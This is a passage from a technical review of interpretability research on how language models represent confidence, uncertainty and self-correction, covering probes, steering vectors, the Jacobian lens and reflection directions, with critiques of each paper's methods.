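In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions. The best predictor of when it abstained was its first-order confidence from the first phase, when it couldn't abstain. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or wording. In the fourth phase, confidence and the instructed threshold had about equal effects on abstention. GPT-4o was very cautious, though, and at 80 per cent confidence it abstained half the time with a threshold of only 46.

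Abstaining didn't remove errors very selectively. Between the first two phases, wrong answers fell by 229 and right answers fell by 337. Confidence can evidently influence a model's behaviour without predicting very well whether its answers are correct.

The steering experiment used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Without steering, Gemma abstained 28.2 per cent of the time. This rose to 66.5 per cent with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0 per cent with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The effect is large, but partly because of how the researchers built the steering vector. They contrasted questions by their margin, which is the probability of the best real option minus the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. The vector was therefore partly a direction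 for answering rather than abstaining. For the same reason, the finding that 67 per cent of the effect passed through a shift in this margin is weak evidence about the mechanism. The results from the second and fourth phases are better evidence that confidence matters, because the researchers measured confidence before abstaining was an option.

Reported confidence also predicted abstention. In all four models tested, reported and first-order confidence each added predictive information that the other lacked, and the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Linear probes on Gemma's activation at the last token before its answer explained 58 per cent of the variance in first-order confidence and 39 per cent of the variance in reported confidence. Most of the information the activation carried about one could not be predicted from the other. Kumaran and colleagues say that this fits a second-order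 account but doesn't establish it.

### What reported confidence tracks

Reported confidence may not be simply a readout of the token probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares how well reported confidence predicts whether the answer is right with how well it predicts whether the model will later stand by the answer. The model first answered and rated its confidence, without being told what came next. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

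The measure was AUROC, which for correctness is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation). Across four ordinary models and two sets of questions, ratings on the ten-step scale had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65 for correctness, and first-order confidence had 0.62 to 0.80. In every case, the ratings' AUROC was higher for the later decision than for correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26. For first-order confidence, the typical difference was close to zero.

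This gap could arise even if the ratings contained only an estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its internal rating fell below some cut-off, the rating would predict the decision perfectly, even if it were a poor estimate of whether the answer was right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of reported confidence that first-order confidence could account for. The rest still predicted the decision, but was barely better than chance at predicting correctness. Kumaran interprets this remainder as readiness to commit, though it could also be noise. The gap also appeared in four reasoning models.

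In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the activation just after the answer predicted whether the model would abstain, before any mention of abstaining. It predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness. The components for the decision and for correctness were also roughly perpendicular, but this is less informative because almost any two unrelated vectors would be. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to reported confidence changed how often the model abstained.

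"Commitment" here means being willing to give a user an answer, whereas Cheng and colleagues use the word for proposing an answer and then stopping. The two may be related, but the shared name is not a reason to assume that they have the same direction.

### Actual accuracy and reported confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for actual accuracy and reported confidence in the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model. They had each model answer every question 50 times and used the share of correct answers as its actual accuracy. To get its reported confidence, they told the model to rate a problem without solving it. They then trained separate linear probes to predict each quantity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55 per cent of the variance in accuracy and 85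 per cent of the variance in reported confidence on new questions. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

The researchers also compared ten-dimensional subspaces. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated this until they had ten directions for each quantity. The mean principal angle between the two subspaces was 76.0° to 79.6°, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1° for random subspaces. The random figure is below 90° because the researchers had first reduced the activations to 200 dimensions. The smallest angle at any layer was 56.8°, so the two subspaces never shared a dimension.

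Removing one subspace and testing the other probe gave a similar result. The probe for reported confidence kept 96 to 99 per cent of its explanatory power without the accuracy subspace. The probe for accuracy kept 72 to 96 per cent without the confidence subspace, so there was some overlap at certain layers. Removing a quantity's own subspace left its probe with no explanatory power. This is much better evidence of separation than a low cosine similarity, although it only shows what a probe can read and doesn't establish what the model uses.

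The angle also depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar used differences in means instead of probe weights, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26 if the prompt asked the model only to rate the problem, but fell as low as −0.63 if it asked the model to rate and solve it. They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the prompt's last token, so the model hadn't done any reasoning yet. A simpler explanation is that with this prompt the model gave higher ratings to questions it was likely to get wrong. The high-confidence group would then contain many of the same questions as the low-accuracy group, which would make the cosine negative however the model represented either quantity.

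The paper also uses this separation to bring the model's reported confidence closer to its accuracy. A probe estimated the model's accuracy on each question, and steering then made the model report approximately that number. On competition-style maths problems, the average gap between reported confidence and accuracy fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. Because the steered model is in effect repeating the probe's estimate, the improvement shows that the activations contain useful information about accuracy, but not that the model now uses that information itself when it reports confidence.

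If these results carry over to reasoning models, a model's reported confidence will be a poor guide to whether it is right, and the same activations may contain a better one. The results also matter for steering, because making a model report less confidence does not necessarily change how likely it is to be wrong, or its internal estimate of that likelihood. Researchers who use a direction extracted from reported confidence, as Cheng and colleagues do, may therefore learn how the model's willingness to stand by an answer affects backtracking, but little about how its sense of its own accuracy does.

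Different measures of a model's internal confidence can give different results. Gani and colleagues applied their three estimates of internal confidence to QwQ-32B on several sets of problems. The estimate from final-layer activations was highest on competition maths (0.885) and lowest on a set of multi-step puzzles (0.736). The estimate from repeated sampling was slightly higher on the puzzles (0.806) than on competition maths (0.787).

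### The Jacobian lens

The confidence directions in these experiments came from labelled or scored examples. Another approach starts from the words a model might use to express doubt and works backwards to the activations that would lead it to say them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic developed a tool for this, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

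After its last layer, a model multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Each row of this matrix is a direction for one token, but only at the last layer. The corresponding direction at an earlier layer depends on how a small change there affects the final activation. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. It gives the change in each entry of the final activation per unit of change in each entry of the earlier one.

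The effects differ from one text to another, so Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over 1,000 ordinary texts, and over the current token and all later ones. Multiplying a token's row of the unembedding by this average gives its direction at the earlier layer:

direction for a token = its row of the unembedding × average Jacobian

Suppose the stream has two entries, and the row for "unclear" is (2, 0), so only the first entry matters at the end. Suppose also that adding 1 to the first entry at a middle layer raises the final first entry by 1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 0.5. The direction for "unclear" at the middle layer is then (2, 1). The second entry counts because later layers add half of it to the first.

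A projection onto this direction measures how strongly the activation disposes the model to say the word, now or later, even if the model never says it. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the response. They argue that such representations work like a shared workspace, which the model uses for both silent reasoning and speech.

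The paper describes the lens as giving an approximate and incomplete picture of the workspace. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it misses many others. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mostly show the next word.

Critics mostly accept that the lens finds something real, but they object to treating its directions as exact. An average over ordinary text is a crude estimate, so the lens will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. These errors do more harm in interventions than in readings, because subtracting an inexact direction removes only part of the concept and also disturbs something else. The lens also shows what the model is representing but not how the model computed it. These critics therefore consider the lens better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

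### From doubt words to U-Space

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, used the lens to build a four-dimensional subspace for uncertainty. (This is a different Braun from the one who studied unreliable steering vectors.) Each dimension stands for a reason to be unsure: ambiguity, incomplete information, conflicting evidence, and general uncertainty with no particular cause. They construct it as follows:

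1. They take 61 words that express uncertainty and 348 that express certainty from published lists. A separate language model assigns each word to one of the four categories by its meaning. "Unclear" goes to ambiguity, "unknown" to incompleteness, "contradictory" to conflicting evidence and "doubtful" to general uncertainty. They drop words that aren't single tokens.
2. They use the Jacobian lens to find each word's direction at a layer two thirds of the way through the model.
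3. In each category, they average the directions of the uncertainty words and subtract the average for the certainty words. This removes what the two groups have in common and leaves one axis per category.
4. They turn the four axes until they are all at right angles. If the axes are the columns of a matrix B, the result is U = B(BᵀB)^(−1/2), the perpendicular set that stays as close as possible to the original axes.

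The U-Lens readout projects a token's activation onto the four axes, giving four numbers that can be negative. It rescales these as a vector to length 1, replaces each number a with ln(1 + e^(2a)), which is always positive, and takes the length of the new vector as the score. A negative reading for conflict therefore can't cancel a strong one for ambiguity.

Because of rescaling, the score depends on the activation's direction within the subspace and not on its magnitude there. A token with readings of 0.001 on all four axes therefore scores higher (2.63) than a token with 0.2 on ambiguity and 0 on the others (2.44). Braun and colleagues say that rescaling discards the strength of the projection. This means the score isn't an amount of doubt in the ordinary sense.

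The measure for a whole trace is the score at the marker that ends the reasoning, multiplied by the trace's average token entropy. This combines a second-order signal with a first-order one. The method requires no labels for right and wrong answers, and no extra runs of the model once the average Jacobian is computed.

### Trace length as a confound

Braun and colleagues tested the score on three reasoning models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, with 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They measured how well it separated wrong answers from right ones, using AUROC in per cent, where 50 is chance.

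The number of tokens the model had written, used alone as an uncertainty score, reached 68.6, about as good as most of the specialised methods in the comparison. Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces, with median lengths 1.3 to 4.8 times those for right answers, presumably because harder problems lead to both. Any measure that grows with trace length will therefore seem to detect uncertainty.

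To control for this, the researchers sorted the responses into ten groups by length and calculated the AUROC within each. Length alone then fell to 52.4. A method that estimates uncertainty by adding noise to the model's weights fell from 69.6 to about 60. The U-Lens lost only 1.8 points. The figures with length controlled were:

| Score | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 52.1 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
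| Average token entropy | 66.1 | 68.9 | 62.6 |
| U-Space reading alone | 66.3 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| U-Lens (entropy × reading) | 68.4 | 71.0 | 68.3 |
| Best competing method | 66.2 | 69.1 | 63.6 |

The combination beat each of its parts in every model, which supports the idea that first-order and second-order uncertainty carry different information. But the advantage is modest. Given a right and a wrong answer of similar length, the U-Lens scores the wrong one higher about 7 times in 10.

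Someone who only wants to catch errors has no reason to discard length as a signal. Without length control, the results are also less clear. In Magistral, the U-Lens scored 65.7 while length alone scored 67.8, and in Gemma the noise-based method did best. But controlling for length is essential for finding out what a direction represents, because a direction for doubt, as with RISE's reflection features, might track only length.

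In a further experiment, the researchers directly varied the length of Gemma 4's reasoning. They asked it easy questions, such as what colour snow is, and filled its reasoning with counting, from a few numbers up to 20,000 tokens, before the same correct answer. As the counting got longer, scores that add up uncertainty over tokens kept rising, while scores that average it fell towards the value for counting. The U-Space reading changed a little and then levelled off, because it comes from a single token. The full U-Lens score would be less stable, because it includes the average entropy.

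The U-Lens appears to detect more than the number of uncertainty words in a trace. Counting those words gave an AUROC of only 52 to 59 with length controlled. In Gemma 4, 77 per cent of the traces contained none of them, and the U-Lens did as well on these traces (68.6) as on the whole set. This is good evidence that a model can represent uncertainty that its trace does not express. The signal is faint, though. When the researchers used the Jacobian lens in the usual way, by listing the words it ranks highest at the end of the reasoning, an uncertainty word appeared in the top 15 in at most 0.1 per cent of traces.

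Probes trained on right and wrong answers had average AUROCs of 75 to 82, without length control, on the benchmark they were trained on, but dropped to between 60 and 69 on the other benchmarks. A simpler method, which used the difference in mean activations between wrong and right answers, dropped by only 1 to 4 points. Much of what the more flexible probes learned was evidently specific to one kind of question.

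### Are there four kinds of uncertainty in the model?

The four axes of U-Space are perpendicular because step 4 makes them so, and it would do the same to almost any four vectors. The right angles are therefore not a finding about the model, though they are convenient for reading four separate numbers. If two of the original axes had a cosine of 0.6, an angle of 53°, the procedure would turn each outward by about 18° to reach 90°. If the cosine were 0.95, it would turn each by 36°, and two nearly identical axes would end up looking unrelated.

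Braun and colleagues don't report the cosines before step 4, which would be informative. In a related experiment on Qwen3.5, they wrote twelve pairs of problems for each kind of uncertainty. In one pair for ambiguity, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64. One version says "It" was three quarters full, and the other names the van. In a pair for conflicting evidence, two equally reliable documents give different opening balances for an account in one version and the same balance in the other. For each kind of uncertainty, they computed a direction from the difference in average activation between the two versions, without using a word list.

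The directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence overlap, with pairwise cosines of 0.51, 0.60 and 0.65. The comparison left out general uncertainty, which the researchers had read at a different token. One likely reason for the overlap is that none of the uncertain versions has a straightforward answer. However, the size of the cosines is hard to interpret, because each direction came from only twelve pairs and there was no shuffled-label baseline.

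The directions seem to differ in content. The researchers used the Jacobian lens to find the words closest to each direction. It gave "ambiguous" for ambiguity, "controversial" and "contentious" for conflicting evidence, and words for "cannot" and "unable to" in several languages for incompleteness. The problems contained no such vocabulary. So Qwen3.5 probably represents a common element of uncertainty together with something about its cause, rather than four independent quantities.

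A direct test would check whether each axis detects its own kind of uncertainty better than the general axis does. Braun and colleagues ran this test for emotions, using axes built in the same way. Among online comments expressing negative feelings, the sadness axis identified the sad ones with an AUROC of 67.0, compared with 43.0 for a general axis for negative feeling. They report neither this test for the kinds of uncertainty nor a comparison of four axes with one.

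The researchers instead show readings for individual responses. When asked whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia, Qwen3.5 replied that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness, and that Hamlet did love Ophelia, though he rejected her cruelly. The reading was mostly incompleteness at "specifies" and conflicting evidence at "love", which makes sense, but it was ambiguity at "play", which is harder to explain. In other examples, the researchers highlight the top tenth of readings in each response, so some readings would be highlighted even if the model had no uncertainty.

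### Steering along the four axes

Braun and colleagues also steered Qwen3.5 along each axis separately. They added a vector at 23 consecutive layers, with its length set to a fixed percentage of the activation's length, between 3 and 17 per cent. In one set of examples, they steered only while the model processed a question, not while it answered. In another, they added the ambiguity axis for 50 tokens in the middle of the reasoning. The text up to that point was identical with and without steering, so any later difference must come from the steering or its effects on the text that followed. The model's reasoning became hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions.

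These are individual examples from one model. The researchers don't report how often steering worked, whether each axis produced its own kind of doubt, or what equally long vectors for unrelated words would have done. A more basic problem is that the Jacobian lens defines a word's direction by its effect on the probability of saying that word. Adding a direction built from "unclear" and "doubtful" should therefore make the model say such words, whether or not it uses that direction when it is unsure without steering.

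It would be more informative to subtract the axes from Qwen3.5's activations when the model already has good reason for doubt, as with the two conflicting account balances. If the model no longer detected the conflict, the axes would be part of how it detects it. If it still detected the conflict but no longer mentioned it, the axes would be part of how it reports it.

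## What self-correction consists of inside the model

In the invented trace, the model first notes that it has counted 12 twice. It then writes that adding the two counts can't work and that it will take out the overlap, and finally it calculates 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. Self-correction therefore has at least three parts: noticing a possible error, deciding to revise, and carrying out the revision. Each can happen without the others. A model that ends a trace in resignation has noticed a problem but doesn't revise it. R1, on the other hand, kept rereading the robe problem although there was no error.

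A direction labelled "self-correction" or "reflection" could capture any of these parts. If it captures noticing a possible error, it should have a lot in common with uncertainty. If it captures the decision to revise, it could be separate from uncertainty but hard to tell apart from a general tendency to keep going.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured how often a model notices its wrong answers, changes them, and gets the new answers right. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. Out of every 100 wrong answers, it flagged 32 as wrong and changed 31 of those. It accepted the other 68 as correct but still changed about 18 of them. When it changed an answer, the new one was right only 28 to 40 per cent of the time, whether or not it had flagged the old one.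 Noticing an error therefore strongly affected whether the model changed its answer, but had little effect on whether the new answer was right. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, cites earlier work in which models corrected their reasoning better when someone told them where the error was, which also suggests that finding an error and fixing it are different abilities.

### Noticing an error

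For simple arithmetic, a model's activations can contain the right answer even when it writes a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on sums of three-digit numbers. The probes could recover both the model's answer and the correct one, even when they differed. Error detectors based on the activations were over 90 per cent accurate. Similar probes worked on additions within longer solutions, and asking the model to redo only the flagged steps improved its accuracy.

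It is harder to show that a model detects errors in longer reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to predict whether a solution's answer was wrong from the solution's last activation. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.85 in an R1-derived model. The Qwen model still rated its confidence in wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as for right ones (4.87). Activations from the first step alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier given only the words of that step reached 0.59.

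Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors and conceal them, but much of what the probe detects is probably the difficulty of the problem. That would explain how it can predict failure before the model has made a mistake. Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem controls for difficulty. In the ordinary models, wrong solutions did get somewhat higher error scores. In the R1-derived model they didn't, although only 14 problems had both kinds of solution. The probe was also little use for choosing among 12 solutions to the same problem. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the solutions it selected were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for random choice and 75 per cent for a majority vote. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it did slightly worse than random choice.

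Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to fix errors. Subtracting the probe's direction during generation raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Asking the model to retry every problem lowered accuracy by 3 points, and retrying only the problems it had got wrong raised it by 1 point. Yuan and colleagues call the signal diagnostic rather than causal, mainly because mixing in activations from a correct solution made accuracy collapse, in one case from 65 per cent to zero. But this only shows that mixing activations disrupts the model. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent, though the percentages suggest that it was tested on only 15 problems.

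### Correctness as a direction

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, avoid some of these difficulties by training a tiny 3-million-parameter model on a task called ChainSearch. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in the television game *Countdown*. When it abandons a branch of the search, it writes BACK and restores an earlier state.

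Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 10 and the target is 50. If the model starts with 3 + 5 = 8, it has 8 and 10 left, from which it can make only 2, 18 or 80. The state is a dead end, so the model should go back and try 5 × 10. Whether a state can still lead to the target is a matter of arithmetic, so the researchers don't need a judge to label it. (The paper's own example of a dead end is mistaken, however. It has the numbers 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 and the target 425, and 450 − (3 × (50 ÷ 10) + 10) is 425. This may be a slip in the illustration only.)

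Nwadike and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the current state could still reach the target and whether the final answer would be right. The AUROC for the final answer was above chance early in the trace and rose to about 0.94 by the end. The probe directions for the two predictions had cosines of only around 0.5 even in the attention heads (the units of the attention step), where they were most similar, so the model evidently represents the two as related but distinct.

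They then steered with three kinds of vector: probe weights, differences in means, and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. None reliably helped. In one comparison on 256 problems, the difference-in-means vector corrected five answers and spoiled four, the optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three, and the probe vector, applied to all 22 attention heads, corrected three and spoiled seven. When they steered more often, more answers changed, mostly for the worse.

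This is good evidence that decoding correctness doesn't give researchers a way to increase it, but weaker evidence about whether the model uses the signal. A reading of "dead end" is useful if it makes the model write BACK. Steering towards "live" can't make a dead end live and might keep the model there longer, while steering towards "dead end" might make it leave good branches. Accuracy could therefore fail to improve even if the signal is what triggers backtracking. Steering did change how often the model wrote BACK, but the researchers judged the directions mainly by whether results improved. A better test of whether the model uses the signal would be to steer towards "dead end" in live states and count how often the model writes BACK.

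The result may also depend on which attention heads one steers. *COMPASS* (2026) likewise extracts a direction for correct attempts, but steers only the heads where intervening changes the model's answer. It finds that many heads encode correctness but very few affect the output. Nwadike and colleagues compared random heads with those that best separated correct from incorrect traces, so they may have missed the few that affect the output. Alternatively, a model this small, trained to imitate a search algorithm, may have no such heads.

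### A direction the base model already has

The clearest evidence about what happens before a model backtracks comes from Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They studied an R1-derived model with 8 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made it. The reasoning model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences that backtracked. The researchers then computed a difference-in-means vector in an unusual way:

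- They took activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking sentence, which usually includes the start of the previous sentence. Vectors from these tokens steered better than vectors from the backtracking itself.
- They fed the reasoning model's traces through the base model and used the base model's activations.

Adding this vector at layer 10 of 32 made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector computed from the reasoning model's activations worked about equally well, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. But neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues infer that the base model already represents something that tends to come before backtracking, and that reasoning training teaches the model to act on it. In terms of the three parts, this would mean that training added the link from noticing to deciding.

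The vector had a much larger effect on backtracking than any of the controls, which were the average activation, random noise, a stronger copy of the current activation, and the vectors for deduction and initialising. Noise also increased backtracking somewhat, while the text stayed coherent. That could mean that the model detects when something is wrong with its activations, or simply that "wait" is a likely word whenever the computation goes slightly wrong.

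The vector doesn't directly promote the word "wait". Ward and colleagues applied the logit lens, which multiplies the vector by the unembedding as if no further layers followed, and found that it didn't significantly promote "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did promote these words, but steered less well. The logit lens ignores the remaining 22 layers, which must somehow turn the vector into "wait", since steering with it produces that word. Comparing the vector with the Jacobian lens's direction for "wait" at layer 10 would show how much it already disposes the model to say the word.

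Ward, Lin and colleagues say in a post about the work that they investigated whether the backtracking direction represents uncertainty, with inconclusive results. The published controls also leave out the most relevant vector, the one for uncertainty estimation. This omission matters because the extraction method makes an overlap likely. If the sentence before backtracking is often a statement of doubt, averaging over its opening tokens will produce something like a doubt vector. Labelling errors may add to the problem. When the researchers read examples themselves, they found that GPT-4o had labelled some backtracking sentences as uncertainty estimation. Such errors can give the two extracted vectors a positive cosine even if the underlying directions are perpendicular.

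The direction isn't a reliable sign of backtracking either. It is active on many tokens in all sorts of contexts, sometimes with no backtracking afterward, and backtracking also occurs without it. Steering with the direction induces backtracking only at moderate strengths, not small ones. The researchers suspect that it is one of several cues that together trigger backtracking.

Their measure of success is also limited because it counts words. Of the sentences containing "wait" that the model wrote without steering, GPT-4o classified 63 per cent as backtracking. Under the strongest steering they checked, it classified 48 per cent as backtracking. Some of the additional uses of "wait" under steering therefore probably do not involve backtracking.

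### Can a base model reflect?

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems to contradict the null result in the base model. They computed a vector from the difference between activations at the token just before "wait" and activations at the same kind of token, such as a full stop, when no reflection followed within 100 tokens. Matching the tokens in this way keeps the current token's identity out of the vector. Adding the vector to Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't a reasoning model, raised its accuracy on competition-style maths problems from 44.8 to 56.8 per cent and roughly doubled the length of its responses. Length alone doesn't explain the gain, since forcing the model to continue by inserting "wait" made responses even longer but raised accuracy only to 46.0 per cent.

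The two results may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Ward and colleagues counted "wait" and "hmm", while Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and length. Zhu and colleagues also noticed that pretrained models use different words when they reflect, such as "reconsider". A base model that rechecked its work without saying "wait" or "hmm" would score zero on Ward and colleagues' measure. The studies also used different models and took their vectors from different positions. A vector from the token just before "wait" is probably closer to the decision to reflect than one from the previous sentence.

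A separate experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests how weak the decision to reflect is before reasoning training. A pretrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reflected spontaneously in 0.6 per cent of cases. When they gave it a reasoning model's trace up to the point where that model wrote "wait", it reflected in 18.6 per cent of cases, whereas the reasoning model almost always did. The pretrained model could evidently detect some of these points as places to reconsider, but it usually continued without reflecting.

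### Features that raise or lower "wait"

A single average may combine several reasons for reconsidering. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, tried to separate them with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once so that each feature has a direction in both. They used the same pair of models as Ward and colleagues, at layer 15, and learned 32,768 features. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of "wait" at the token just before that word, using the gradient approximation from attribution patching. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

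The features that raised it were mostly active on the words "wait" and "but". Strengthening them often produced a string of repeated waits, so many of them seem to represent little more than the word. Strengthening one of them instead made the model recall loosely related facts. The features that lowered it were more varied. Strengthening them made the model return to its initial approach, say repeatedly that it didn't know, or finish, depending on the feature.

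Features for doubt and for starting again make "wait" less likely because they favour other phrases, such as "I don't know" or "Let me go back", and the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1. A lower probability of "wait" therefore means that the model is less likely to begin a correction with that word, but not necessarily that it is less likely to correct itself.

Steering some features made the model express doubt, while steering others made it start again. This is thin evidence that the two behaviours are separate inside the model. The researchers steered all 100 features on only one problem, finding three primes that add up to 100, and the steered text was often garbled. Steering the uncertainty feature made the model repeat "I don't know" over and over, so the feature might represent the phrase rather than uncertainty. They also tested four of the features on 100 maths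 problems, steering only the first 100 tokens. Three features that made "wait" less likely left accuracy between 79 and 84 per cent, close to the 81 per cent without steering. The fourth, which made "wait" more likely, cut accuracy to 61 per cent. All four made responses longer, by 21 to 45 per cent.

### What reflection directions capture

Three other papers extract a direction for reflection: *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (Chang, Lee and Wu, 2025), *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) and *Reflection Steering* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026). These papers and the one by Zhu and colleagues use four different contrasts.

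| Study | Reflection | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Token just before "wait" | Same kind of token, no reflection soon after |
| Chang and colleagues | "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check", added by the researchers | "Answer", "Result" or "Output", or a neutral symbol |
| Yan and colleagues | First token of steps with phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check" | First token of other steps |
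| Hu and colleagues | All tokens in reflective passages | All tokens in other passages |

Only Zhu and colleagues' contrast is clearly about the moment before the model commits to reflecting. In the contrasts used by Chang and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues, the model is often already processing a word like "Wait", so the direction will partly represent having just seen that word. Hu and colleagues average over whole passages, which mixes the decision to reflect with everything the model does while it checks its work.

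Chang and colleagues gave two small models school-level maths problems with deliberately flawed solutions and added one word or symbol at the end. Qwen2.5-3B then got the right answer in 40 per cent of cases on average after words such as "Wait", 30 per cent after a neutral symbol and 5 per cent after words such as "Answer". The model had to find and fix the error, but the experiment didn't test whether it would correct its own reasoning or decide to look for an error, because the researchers supplied both the flawed solutions and the cue.

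A search of the vocabulary also found other words whose activations pointed the same way. For Qwen, these included "However" and "Verify", but also "Then". "Then" doesn't signal reconsideration, yet it gave an accuracy of 46 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for "Wait". The direction therefore seems to largely represent continuing to reason instead of answering at once. This would also explain why steering away from reflection had a larger effect than steering towards it, because a model that stops reasoning can't find its error, but may still miss it if it continues.

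### Does the reflection direction contain uncertainty?

Yan and colleagues make the most direct claim that reflection depends on uncertainty. They found that reflection took up 23.2 per cent of an R1-derived Llama model's reasoning tokens on school-level maths and 35.9 per cent on competition-style problems. They steered only at the start of each step, because steering at every token degraded the text. In the best case, a 14-billion-parameter model used 43.2 per cent fewer tokens on the school-level problems, and its accuracy barely changed (95.15 to 95.07 per cent). The Llama model used 31.6 per cent fewer tokens on the competition-style problems, but its accuracy fell by 3.8 points, with the largest loss, 6.8 points, on problems of medium difficulty. Its accuracy barely fell on the hardest problems, which it mostly got wrong even without steering.

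To test for uncertainty, Yan and colleagues projected the activation at the end of the reasoning onto the reflection direction and trained a classifier to predict from these projections whether the answer was right. The AUROC was 0.85 for the 14-billion-parameter model, 0.77 for Llama and 0.56 for QwQ-32B. A classifier that used the whole final-layer activation reached 0.72, 0.74 and 0.56 on the same models. They conclude that the reflection direction encodes the model's uncertainty.

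However, the classifier used one projection for the attention step and one for the MLP step in every layer, rather than a single projection overall. For Llama, this gave 64 numbers. Since many layers contain information about correctness, 64 projections onto random directions might predict it too, and the paper doesn't report this control. The comparison classifier used only the last layer. For QwQ-32B, neither classifier did much better than chance.

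Their other evidence is token entropy. Across about 50,000 pairs of consecutive steps, average entropy was 0.73 before a reflection step and 0.60 before other steps, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a step that precedes reflection has higher entropy than one that doesn't about 61% of the time. The difference is real but small, and harder problems could cause both high entropy and frequent reflection. Comparing steps within the same problem would control for problem difficulty. The results show an association between reflection and first-order uncertainty, but not that uncertainty triggers reflection.

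### Removing "general reasoning"

Hu and colleagues suspected that suppressing a simple reflection direction makes the model worse because the direction also contains useful reasoning. They therefore averaged the activations of reflective and other passages together to get what they called a general-reasoning direction, and removed it from the reflection direction. They also removed noise from the direction and steered only at layers where steering had worked well in small tests. During generation, they removed 30 per cent of each activation's projection onto the final direction. On competition-style maths, Qwen3-30B-A3B then used 21.8 per cent fewer reasoning tokens with practically the same accuracy. The average saving across three models and two benchmarks was 16.9 per cent.

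They tested the effect of the removal on 198 graduate-level science questions. With the removal, the model used 20.9 per cent fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at 70.7 per cent. Without it, the model used 43.4 per cent fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell to 67.2 per cent, which is seven fewer correct answers. They take this as evidence that the raw direction mixes reflection with reasoning.

The removed overlap was small, with a median of 0.033, compared with 0.0005 for random directions. If this is a squared cosine, which would fit the value for random directions, the cosine was about 0.18. Even a small overlap can have a large effect because all activations share a big common component. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation is (100, 2), where the first entry is common to all activations and the second represents reflection. The raw direction is (0.18, 0.98), and the projection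 onto it is about 20, of which 18 comes from the common part. Removing 30 per cent of the projection takes away 6 units. With the cleaned direction (0, 1), the projection is only 2, and removing 30 per cent takes away 0.6. The intervention is therefore ten times as strong with the raw direction, and it would be nearly as strong if the model weren't reflecting at all, because most of the projection comes from the common part.

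The drop in accuracy may have little to do with reasoning. An average of activations over reasoning traces contains whatever those activations have in common, and much of that could be present in any text. Calling this average general reasoning would require showing that it differs from the average over other text, such as news articles. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the average is only a rough stand-in for general reasoning. Their result does show that researchers should remove the common component from a reflection direction before steering with it or comparing it with another direction.

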